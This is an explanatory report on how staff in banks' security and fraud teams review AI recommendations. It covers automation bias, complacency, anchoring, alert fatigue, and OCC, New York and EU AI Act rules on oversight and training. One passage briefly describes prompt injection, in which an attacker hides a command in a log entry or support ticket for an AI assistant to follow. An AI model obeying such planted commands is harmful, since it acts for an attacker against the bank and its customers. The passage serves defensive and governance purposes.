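# Human oversight and operator training for AI-assisted security decisions in regulated financial firms

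## AI recommendations in a bank's security work and the people who review them

In a bank's security work, human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a member of staff checks an AI system's recommendations and can stop the bank from acting on them. Banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms use these systems to sort warnings of cyber attacks and flag payments that look fraudulent. Some also propose responses, such as disconnecting a computer from the network or freezing an account. The systems make mistakes, and the firms rely on staff to catch them. The reviewer is the person who checks a recommendation and can accept, change or reject it. Writers on automation often call this person the operator.

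Human review is meant to limit operational errors, which are losses or disruptions caused by failed processes, people or systems. Examples include closing a warning about a real break-in and mistakenly freezing a company's payroll account on payday. Both can begin with a wrong AI output, but the harm usually happens because someone accepted that output or nobody reviewed it.

### From detection to containment

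Much of this work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors a firm's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts usually work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes a first tier that does the initial sorting, a second that investigates incidents, and a third that does forensic work and hunts for intruders that alarms have missed.

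In a hypothetical case, a laptop in a bank's payments department runs a long, scrambled command at 2:10 a.m. in PowerShell, a tool for administering Windows computers. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors individual machines, matches the command to a rule and sends an alert to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs and alerts from across the firm. So far, the only person who has made a decision is the engineer who wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier.

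The next step is alert triage, which means deciding which automated warnings to close, investigate or escalate. An AI system first compares the command with past alerts and looks up who owns the laptop, then either closes the alert or passes it to a person. If the firm has configured the AI only to suggest closing alerts, a first-tier analyst decides. If the AI can close alerts by itself, the manager who set its limits effectively decides, and the reviewer may never learn that this alert existed.

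If the AI escalates the alert, a first-tier analyst checks the AI's draft against the logs (for example, to see whether the IT department was running maintenance that night) and decides whether to close the case or send it up. A second-tier analyst then works out whether there is an intruder and how far the intruder has got. The next step may be containment, an action that limits a suspected attack or fraud, which here means isolating the laptop. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) system can do that very quickly once someone approves it, but firms differ on who gives the approval. At eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks for attacks, first-line analysts triage alerts and escalate the complex ones, while staff in a separate, more specialised role oversee containment (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs in the SOC*).

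In *Key terms*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, so nothing takes effect without approval. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A bank can use both at once, letting the AI close low-risk alerts under supervision while an incident manager approves every isolation.

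### What a wrong decision costs

Analysts routinely decide whether to close or escalate cyber alerts. An analyst who escalates one wrongly wastes a colleague's time, and the colleague will probably complain. But nobody may complain about a wrong closure, because intruders have reason to stay hidden and the bank may find out weeks later or from somebody else. This makes it hard for analysts to learn from their worst mistakes.

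Fraud decisions work differently. When a customer sends £8,000 to an account she has never paid before, a model scores the payment in progress, and the bank's software holds it if the score is above a certain threshold. A fraud analyst, who may not belong to the SOC, then checks the account history or phones the customer and decides whether to release the money. An unnecessary hold harms the waiting customer immediately, since she might need the payment to complete a house purchase. If the analyst releases a fraudulent payment, the bank may be unable to recover the money.

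Supervisors have noticed the second danger. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance for its examiners titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency's current name for AI. In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig counts systems that release fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses that examiners may look at more closely.

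A bank can cause an outage itself when it isolates a machine to contain a suspected attack. Isolating one laptop by mistake interrupts an employee's work for a morning, but isolating a server that processes payments could stop thousands of customers from paying anyone, and reconnecting it would not fix payments that had already missed their deadlines. Waiting is also risky because it gives a real attacker more time. The reviewer therefore has to judge both whether the AI is right about the attack and whether the proposed response is proportionate, since the AI can identify an attack correctly and still recommend a disproportionate response.

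### Scores, summaries and actions

AI recommendations can reach the reviewer in quite different forms. The oldest is a score, a number that the bank's software uses to rank cases or compares with a threshold. It comes from a classifier, a model that has learned from past alerts or payments to tell one category from another. A fraud score of 0.9 does not by itself explain why a case looks suspicious, and it may not mean a 90% chance of fraud. That depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

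A written summary comes from a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. The summary describes what apparently happened on the laptop and often ends with a verdict and a proposed next step. It is much easier to read than raw logs, but an invented detail looks the same as a real one. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study of an AI assistant in a university's SOC, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a draft by the assistant that named a suspicious internet domain found neither in the alert nor in the results of any lookup. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from.

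An action changes something in the bank's systems. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions through other software with limited supervision. With the right permissions, it could isolate the laptop without waiting for anyone. Those permissions matter more than the model's sophistication. Greenberg Traurig cites an OCC example in which a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may pose a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The university's assistant was also an agent, because it used each result to choose its next lookup, but it had read-only access, so a run that went wrong wasted an investigation without changing the SOC's systems.

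An AI assistant with permission to act is also a target for attackers. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so an attacker can hide a command in a log entry or a support ticket that the model may follow. This is called prompt injection. Ankit Gupta of the car lender Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of the food company Tyson Foods warned of it in a 2026 security conference talk, which American Banker covered in *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026). Their teams followed a rule they called "no gate, no action", under which the assistant reads and drafts by default and an analyst approves any response.

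In practice, these forms overlap. A reviewer who clicks "approve" under a summary is approving an action, but she may have focused only on the summary's text.

### How a review goes wrong

An override occurs when a reviewer rejects or changes an AI recommendation. A firm wants appropriate reliance, which means that reviewers accept the AI's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Neither a high nor a low number of overrides shows that reviewers are doing this.

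In the laptop example, the analyst makes an omission error if the command was an attack and they missed it because the AI did not flag it. Isolating the machine because the AI labelled harmless maintenance an attack is a commission error. Both errors may result from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers have tested this bias mainly in aviation, medicine and laboratory tasks. Complacency, a closely related failing, means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant.

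A manager cannot easily spot either habit in the firm's records, because careful and careless acceptances look the same there. One remedy is to place recommendations the firm knows are wrong, called seeded errors, among the real ones and see whether reviewers catch them.

How much reviewers have to catch depends heavily on how rare real attacks are, and an invented bank helps to make this concrete:

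- The bank receives 2,000 alerts a day.
- Of these, 20 are real attacks.
- Its AI system escalates 95% of the real attacks to a reviewer.
- The same system closes 90% of the harmless alerts.

These illustrative numbers describe no actual bank or product, and they are round to keep the sums easy to follow. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real attacks or real fraud, is one alert in a hundred in this bank. That is probably high. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a real attack. SOCs define alerts differently, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but attacks may well make up a far smaller share of the alerts that real reviewers see than they do in this example.

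### How analysts use these tools

Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts typed into GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, during their shifts from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts had volunteered and could use the model for whatever work they liked. eSentire and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, backed the study.

They mostly used it to understand things and to write. About 31% of the queries concerned commands. Typically, the analyst pasted in a line of code and asked what it did, as one might with the scrambled PowerShell command. Another 22% asked for help with text, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% asked directly for a judgement, such as "is this malicious?" Among the 950 queries about commands, where that question would come naturally, the share was 3%, and all of those came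 from seven people.

Singh and colleagues take this to mean that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. That may be right, but the low figure could reflect the tool's limits as much as the analysts' preferences. GPT-4 had no connection to eSentire's internal systems or to the internet, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data, so it lacked most of the evidence needed for a verdict on a whole alert.

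Usage was also very uneven. One analyst submitted about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. However, the most common tasks kept their ranking when the researchers excluded the heaviest users. The study did not measure accuracy or speed, so it cannot show whether anyone made better decisions with GPT-4 than without it.

Practitioners elsewhere describe similar caution. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The posters mostly described language models as decision support. They wrote less often about triage systems with a human in the loop, and only rarely about giving a model full control of the response to an attack. Nobody can verify the posters' jobs, and people who discuss new tools on Reddit are probably keener on them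 than their colleagues.

In the eSentire study, an analyst had to think of a question and bring it to the model. An agent instead starts from the ticket, the SOC's record of an alert, and returns a finished draft with a verdict, whether or not the analyst would have asked for one. For example, the assistant that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, checks outside addresses against threat databases, and writes a report that ends in a recommendation, but the analyst still closes the ticket.

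The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the final reports analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Six experienced analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

| What the analyst kept from the AI's draft | Tickets (of 108) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |

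On the other 34 tickets, the analysts deleted the proposed action and recommended none, but usually kept most of the report. They often knew something the assistant's tools could not supply. Fifteen of the alerts the assistant had marked uncertain came from one detection rule for a tunnelling service, which lets people reach a computer from outside the network. Students set up such tunnels all the time, so the analysts closed those alerts as benign.

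These analysts did not accept every recommendation, but when they disagreed, they almost always judged the alert less serious than the assistant had. In all seven cases of direct conflict, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Analysts chose a more serious verdict than the assistant's on only two tickets, and never added an action it had not proposed. The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but no independent analyst rechecked them, and an attack that both the assistant and the analyst missed would have been recorded the same way. The analysts had also chosen which tickets to give the assistant, so the agreement rates may not apply to a full queue, let alone a bank's.

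Evidence from banks consists mostly of what their security managers say at conferences. iTnews, in *CBA builds two AI agents to boost cyber defences*, reports that Commonwealth Bank in Australia runs two agents. The first takes in new threat intelligence, searches the bank's systems for signs of those threats and gives its findings to an analyst. Andrew Pade, who manages the bank's cyber defence operations, says this takes about 30 minutes, while an analyst used to need a couple of days. The second agent gathers the history and context around a suspicious signal. Pade says the security team still decides what to do about the findings.

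Bendigo Bank, also Australian, expects to go further. Its chief security officer, Gajan Ananthapavan, told a Google Cloud event that the bank would keep people in the loop while it builds confidence in its agents, and would then look for "the right time to pull humans out of the loop" (iTnews, *Bendigo Bank aims to have Australia's "first agentic SOC"*). It is less clear how a bank would know when that time had come. The most obvious evidence would be a long record of reviewers agreeing with an agent, but that would not show whether they had checked its work before agreeing.

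## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Researchers can test whether people check an automated system's work by deciding in advance which recommendations will be wrong and giving participants a reliable way to notice the errors. In these laboratory tests, participants still follow many of the wrong recommendations.

The best-known demonstration is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They had 80 undergraduates use a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not.

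The aid failed to announce six of the session's 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These misses were omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%) even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

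The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A firm that measured only total accuracy would rightly have called the aid a success, but it would have missed the new errors.

### Attention moves elsewhere

In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. People have limited attention and tend to direct it where they expect it to matter. If an aid is nearly always right, checking the underlying data rarely turns up anything new, so people check less often. Complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention, as analysts with a queue of tickets usually do.

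A reviewer may follow the AI when it is wrong even if she honestly says that she does not fully trust it. The students in the simulator, for example, underestimated their aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they believed and what they did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit system displayed a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

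Reviewers may accept some wrong recommendations because they doubt themselves. According to Aviation Today, a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume he has missed something, not that the computer is wrong. An analyst could easily do the same when a log does not seem to fit the AI's confident summary, especially if the log is hard to read.

A commission error can happen in several ways. The analyst may never open the log, or may open it without taking in the line that contradicts the AI's recommendation. She may also notice the line and explain it away. A firm that records only whether she opened the log cannot distinguish the last two cases from a proper check.

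Sharing the work with a machine also seems to weaken people's sense of responsibility. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt they could shift responsibility to the aid tended to make more errors of both kinds. Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews, and the two groups did not differ significantly in either kind of error. Bank staff are more accountable than student volunteers, so the result may not carry over fully. But a rule that two people must approve an isolation probably gives less protection than it appears to if both rely on the same AI summary.

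### The first answer becomes an anchor

A reviewer often reads the AI's answer before looking at the evidence. People's later judgements tend to shift towards the first information they receive, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this effect in 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. The model made substantial errors on about half of the images.

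The analysis treats a final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

A *w* of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a *w* of 1 means they adopted its answer completely. The two weights, fitted separately, were 0.55 for the person's earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%. With a *w* of 0.44, the final estimate is about 29%. The study used a cut-off of 25% because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells in the sample. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist's final estimate is wrongly above the cut-off, even though it moved less than halfway towards the AI's.

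Giving the AI this much weight may be rational, since averaging two independent estimates often gives a better result than either alone, and the AI reduced the participants' average error. More worryingly, participants still moved towards its poor estimates, though less than towards its good ones.

Participants switched to the AI's side of the cut-off in 67 of the 560 readings with AI. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 created one. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 readings include those in which the AI was right, so the share of misleading recommendations that changed a correct answer must be higher. Some of the 38 may also have been ordinary inconsistency, because pathologists often disagree about such images and nobody repeated the task without AI.

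A security analyst cannot average "benign" and "malicious", so anchoring is more likely to affect which evidence she looks for. If the AI's draft describes the 2:10 a.m. command on the payments laptop as routine maintenance, she may open the maintenance calendar, find an entry for that night and close the alert. If she had started from the raw command, she might have asked what it downloaded.

### Checking costs time

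Checking the aid in Skitka's simulator took only a glance at another part of the screen, and people still skipped it. A bank's reviewers may have to search logs in a different system or phone a laptop's owner in the middle of the night, and they will probably skip many checks that take ten minutes.

Reviewers are sometimes right to accept a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. The hypothetical bank in the previous section receives 2,000 alerts a day, and its AI closes 1,783 of them, including one real attack. At five minutes each, rechecking all the closed alerts would take about 149 hours of work a day. Few managers would pay for that, and an analyst who doesn't recheck every closed alert is not being complacent.

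A simple rule shows when a check is worth making:

*p* × *d* × *c* > *k*

A check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *c* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *c* is the cost the firm would avoid by catching it, and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose one recommendation in 200 is wrong and a check catches half of the errors. If a mistake costs £400, the check saves £1 on average and is probably not worth five minutes of a reviewer's time. If the recommendation is to isolate a payments server and a mistake would cost £200,000, the same check saves £500 on average.

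Nobody knows how often the AI's recommendations are wrong without checking them. A reviewer who has stopped looking for errors will find very few, and may conclude that the AI rarely makes them.

Language models can make reviewers more likely to accept wrong recommendations, because the model's summary is quick to read while the underlying logs are still slow to search. An explanation from the AI may not help, since the reviewer has to check that too.

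### Rare attacks are easier to miss

An analyst who does check a recommendation may still overlook a real attack because she so seldom sees one. People who search for rare things miss a larger share of them than people who search for common things, a pattern called the prevalence effect.

*Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested whether people miss more email attacks when attacks are rare. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so the decline steepened as the rate approached zero.

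One likely reason is that people adjust to what they usually find. After hundreds of harmless messages, they may stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report anything. This avoids false alarms but lets more attacks through.

Sawyer and Hancock called the result a "prevalence paradox". As automatic filters remove more attacks, the few that remain become harder for people to catch. A bank that improves its AI triage may therefore weaken the human check behind it, even if nothing about its staff changes. The total number of missed attacks could still fall because the AI stops many more, but the bank should not assume its analysts will catch the same share of the remaining attacks as before.

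The participants were doing clerical work, not defending a network, and those in the 1% group each saw only three attacks. Attacks may make up much less than 1% of real security alerts. The experiment makes it plausible that analysts miss more attacks because they are so rare, but it cannot show how many more.

### False alarms teach staff to ignore warnings

Reviewers can also reject a correct warning because so many earlier ones were false. In the invented bank, the AI escalates 217 alerts a day, and only 19 are real attacks. An analyst who closed all 217 without reading them would be right 91% of the time and would miss every attack the AI had found.

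Each false alarm makes the next warning a little less convincing to an analyst. This is reasonable up to a point, since a warning that is usually wrong deserves less weight. It becomes dangerous when the analyst stops looking for the details that distinguish a real attack from a false alarm.

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, cite a global survey in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, along with estimates that up to 99% of alerts can be false positives, meaning alarms about harmless activity. They blame overload for the ignored alerts. Disbelief is a different problem, because hiring more analysts could ease overload but would not make anyone take a discredited warning seriously.

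The same analyst can trust an AI too much on some alerts and too little on others. If most alerts are harmless, she may accept "benign" recommendations without checking them because they are nearly always right, and dismiss "malicious" ones because they are often wrong. The analysts' verdicts at the university SOC fit this pattern, although good analysts with a mostly harmless queue could have produced the same record.

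### Experience, AI knowledge and time pressure

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They also doubted that training or instructions would remedy automation bias, although in Skitka's second experiment, teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors.

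The evidence on whether experience reduces the problem is mixed. In the pathology experiment, more experienced staff relied on the AI somewhat less. The estimated difference between people with under five years' experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18 on a reliance scale from 0 to 1, but only two of the 28 participants were in the least experienced group. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them. But Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Perhaps experience helps people reading images resist a wrong suggestion more than it helps pilots notice a problem when no warning appears.

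Reviewers' knowledge of AI, as distinct from their knowledge of the job, may affect how readily they accept its recommendations. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect of AI knowledge in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a national security scenario and could revise their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least AI experience were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

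Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If the pattern holds for bank staff, an introductory AI course could make some reviewers more confident without making them much better at spotting errors. However, the experiment compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone. Its participants were members of the public, most of whom had probably never done similar work.

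Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. The pathology staff were more confident with AI than without it, and the more confident they were in their AI-assisted answers, the more they relied on the AI. Those who had been confident in their unaided judgement relied on the AI slightly less. When a reviewer is sure of an answer she reached with AI, some of that confidence may come from using the AI.

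Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave cybersecurity tasks to 21 master's students. Eleven worked without a language model, and 10 could use any model they liked. The tasks included spotting phishing emails and choosing how to contain an incident.

Students who used a language model generally did better on the easy and medium tasks than those who didn't. The biggest difference was on a legitimate message, which 88% of the students with a model recognised as safe, compared with 18% of those without. But on one hard question, several students with a model chose the wrong defence strategy. The model-assisted group also gave more uniform answers and left out useful measures that some unaided students suggested.

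Pekaric and colleagues interpret some of these results as automation bias, especially among students with lower psychological resilience, which they measured with a questionnaire about recovering from stress. In the group with language models, resilience and accuracy correlated at 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But resilience scores in that group hardly varied (the standard deviation was 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30), so the result depends on small differences among ten people. The researchers also did not plant wrong advice to see who would follow it, so a wrong answer could have come from the model, the student's own reasoning, or a student who chose not to use the model.

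Researchers also disagree about time pressure. The usual argument is that hurried people have less capacity to think and therefore depend more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study that found greater dependence under time pressure and another that found less. In their own experiment, participants judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown:

| Result with AI | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
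|---|---|---|
| Correct answers reversed after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average error across all readings, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Under time pressure, people moved closer to the AI's estimates. Harmful reversals were no more common but seemed larger, though this comparison rests on only 19 cases in each condition. A countdown also differs from a long queue, in which an analyst can spend twenty minutes on one alert and rush through the next ten.

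### Trust and complacency in the CyberAlly exercises

CyberAlly is an AI assistant that researchers built for cyber security wargames. It analyses incoming alerts and suggests responses to the defenders (*CyberAlly*, 2025). Its language model had extra training on two years of simulated incidents. Mohsin and colleagues describe how analysts worked with it in exercises on a simulated seaport, where an attacking team tried to disrupt depth sensors, a conveyor belt and an autonomous train.

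At first, the analysts manually checked everything CyberAlly suggested. As it proved accurate at sorting alerts, they began to intervene only when they thought it necessary. By the final scenario, it handled most routine work by itself. In some later responses, it could isolate machines under set rules while analysts supervised, so the arrangement had shifted from human-in-the-loop towards human-on-the-loop.

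Mohsin and colleagues think CyberAlly had earned the analysts' trust. They report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. They also say that misclassifications were rare and that CyberAlly's clear explanations helped analysts rely on it. Analysts still reversed some blocks it had imposed by mistake, so they had not stopped supervising it altogether.

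The more worrying interpretation is that the analysts became complacent. Complacent analysts would also have checked carefully at first, seen a run of correct answers, and then checked only when something seemed wrong. The faster response times fit both interpretations, because skipping checks saves time whether or not the checks were needed. The number of known mistakes could be low because the people who would have found them were checking less.

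To tell justified trust from complacency, a firm needs to measure how often the AI is wrong without relying on whether reviewers agreed with it. It could have independent analysts recheck a random sample of closed alerts, or insert known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. The case study reports no such test and had no comparison group working without CyberAlly.

Analysts whose trust is justified should check selectively. They might stop verifying routine phishing verdicts but continue to examine any proposal to shut down port equipment, and they should check more after a mistake or when an unfamiliar attack appears. The exercises offer some evidence of selective checking, since people kept control of critical decisions. But the rules required their approval for major actions, and people can approve an action without examining it carefully.

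Defenders in a wargame may also trust an AI's recommendations more than bank analysts should. CyberAlly's training data came from similar exercises, and the defenders knew an attack was coming. Bank analysts face long periods in which almost every alert is harmless, and their systems and attackers keep changing. A tool's accuracy on last year's alerts, or in a simulated port, may be a poor guide to its accuracy against a new kind of attack on a payments network.

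Wrong approvals could also influence later recommendations, because the exercise software logged analysts' decisions and fed them back into CyberAlly's knowledge base. If an analyst approved a wrong verdict without checking it, the next reviewer might see the same mistake supported by an apparently reliable precedent.

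## What financial regulators ask of reviewers and their training

Regulators in several countries now warn banks about staff who approve AI recommendations without examining them, but few of these warnings are legally binding. Regulators can enforce a binding duty, for instance with a fine. Guidance describes what they consider good practice, and departing from it does not in itself break the law. Banks still rarely ignore guidance, because the examiners who inspect them may use it to decide what to look into.

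US regulators have addressed human oversight of AI mostly through guidance, while the European Union has passed laws. The EU's most detailed oversight rules probably don't cover most fraud detection and cybersecurity tools.

### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC issued its framework for examiners on 4 November 2026. It mainly addresses AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or other content. It covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to law firm Jones Day's summary, *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

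The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows. Jones Day describes four illustrative risk tiers. In Tier 4, the lowest, a person controls the tool and no customer or financial data is exposed. In Tier 1, the AI has significant autonomy and could affect customers or their money. An assistant that summarises public threat reports would probably belong in Tier 4, while an agent that releases fraud holds on its own would probably belong in Tier 1. The OCC does not prescribe fixed controls for any tier.

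According to an article in the National Law Review, the OCC counts oversight as human-on-the-loop only if the person actively monitors the system and has a practical ability to intervene. This is stricter than some writers' definitions. If an agent isolates a payments server within two seconds and an analyst reads the notification a minute later, she can reconnect the server, but she had no practical chance to prevent the outage.

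How closely a person should be involved depends on an action's consequences, the system's autonomy and whether the bank can reverse the action. The case for requiring a person's approval in advance is therefore stronger for releasing a held payment than for isolating a laptop, which the bank can reconnect in minutes.

The OCC also says that effective review requires expertise, information, authority and capacity. In the payments laptop case, an analyst has the expertise if she can work out what the scrambled command did, and the information if she can open the original log as well as the AI's summary. She has the authority if she can refuse the isolation at 2:10 a.m. without waking a manager first, and the capacity if she has time to review the evidence.

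A bank can check reviewer capacity with arithmetic. The invented bank's AI escalates 217 alerts a day. One analyst reviewing them for a full eight-hour shift without a break would have just over two minutes for each. Many of her approvals would probably be nominal, however well the bank had trained her.

The OCC warns about this kind of approval. The National Law Review describes a process that is little more than clicking a button, and Greenberg Traurig adds that a high volume of approvals may undermine oversight. Training mainly supplies expertise, which is one of the four conditions. A bank has to provide the other three through its software, staffing and rules on who may decide.

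Lawyers disagree slightly about how firm these conditions are. The National Law Review article says a designated reviewer "must have" all four, while Greenberg Traurig says a reviewer "may need" them. The softer wording fits the rest of the framework better, because the OCC writes mostly about what banks "could" do and what "may" be warranted.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC expressly states the framework creates no new supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. The OCC also does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework therefore does not require banks to put their reviewers through a particular course.

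Jones Day points out that examiners may still refer to the framework during an inspection. An examiner who finds analysts approving isolations without reading them could ask whether the bank is managing its operational risk properly, which supervisors already expect, although she could not accuse the bank of breaching the framework.

The examiner would need evidence of how people carried out the reviews. The OCC prepared its own document with the help of AI and notes that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. A bank could truthfully write the same about every alert in its queue, but that wouldn't show how careful the reviewers had been.

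Greenberg Traurig reports that banks generally remain responsible for an AI system when they outsource its development or hosting. The same presumably holds when a bank pays an outside company to triage its alerts, so the bank would need to know how that company's reviewers work. Banks under state supervision also have a separate AI examination framework to consider, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued in September 2026.

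### Why the April guidance left out generative AI

Seven months earlier, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had issued revised joint guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused, replacing guidance from 2011. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC bulletin that announced the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

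The bulletin does not explain why, but the November framework suggests a likely reason. Banks have traditionally validated a model by testing it at one point in time. Steptoe notes that this may not be enough for systems that can give different outputs to the same input, or whose behaviour changes after a new prompt or a vendor update.

The exclusion means that different guidance can apply to different parts of the same screen. When a fraud analyst opens a held payment, the score probably comes from a statistical model, which the April guidance covers. The written summary beside it comes from a language model and falls under the November framework. If a fixed rule also flagged the payment, that rule is outside the April definition of a model, because the agencies excluded deterministic rule-based processes with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. The November framework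 partly closes this gap, since examiners also consider what a rule-following agent is permitted to do.

The April guidance is no more binding than the November framework. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they say noncompliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They also plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, so more guidance may follow.

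### New York's training rules

New York has binding training rules for financial firms, although they mostly concern attacks on the firm. The state's Department of Financial Services licenses banks, insurers and other financial companies. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires covered firms to give all personnel cybersecurity awareness training at least once a year. The training must cover social engineering, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over money or access. Firms must also give their cybersecurity staff sufficient training to address the relevant risks.

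In October 2024 the department published a letter on cybersecurity risks from AI, which it said imposed no new requirements and was meant to help firms meet their existing duties under Part 500. It recommended that firms teach all staff about social engineering that uses AI, such as a deepfake of an executive's voice. It also recommended that cybersecurity staff learn how attackers use AI and how defenders can use it, and that firms that deploy AI train the relevant staff to secure it against attack.

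This training is useful for a SOC analyst, especially if someone tries to manipulate her AI assistant with a hidden instruction. But a bank could provide all of it without teaching her to recognise when the assistant reaches a wrong verdict without any manipulation.

### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties apply from different dates. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. A bank that buys an alert triage tool is a deployer, while a bank that builds one for its own use is normally both.

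Article 4 has the widest reach because it is not limited to high-risk systems. As amended in 2026, it requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff. The original wording was stronger because it required measures to ensure, as far as firms could, "a sufficient level" of literacy. Under the new version, a regulator will probably find it harder to fault a firm merely because its staff still know too little. Neither version prescribes a course, a test or a number of training hours.

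Articles 14 and 26(2) are much more specific about oversight. They apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they take effect in December 2027 for the uses most relevant to banks. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes Article 14 as requiring that a designated person can oversee, question and override a high-risk system's output.

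The duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act falls mainly on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names.

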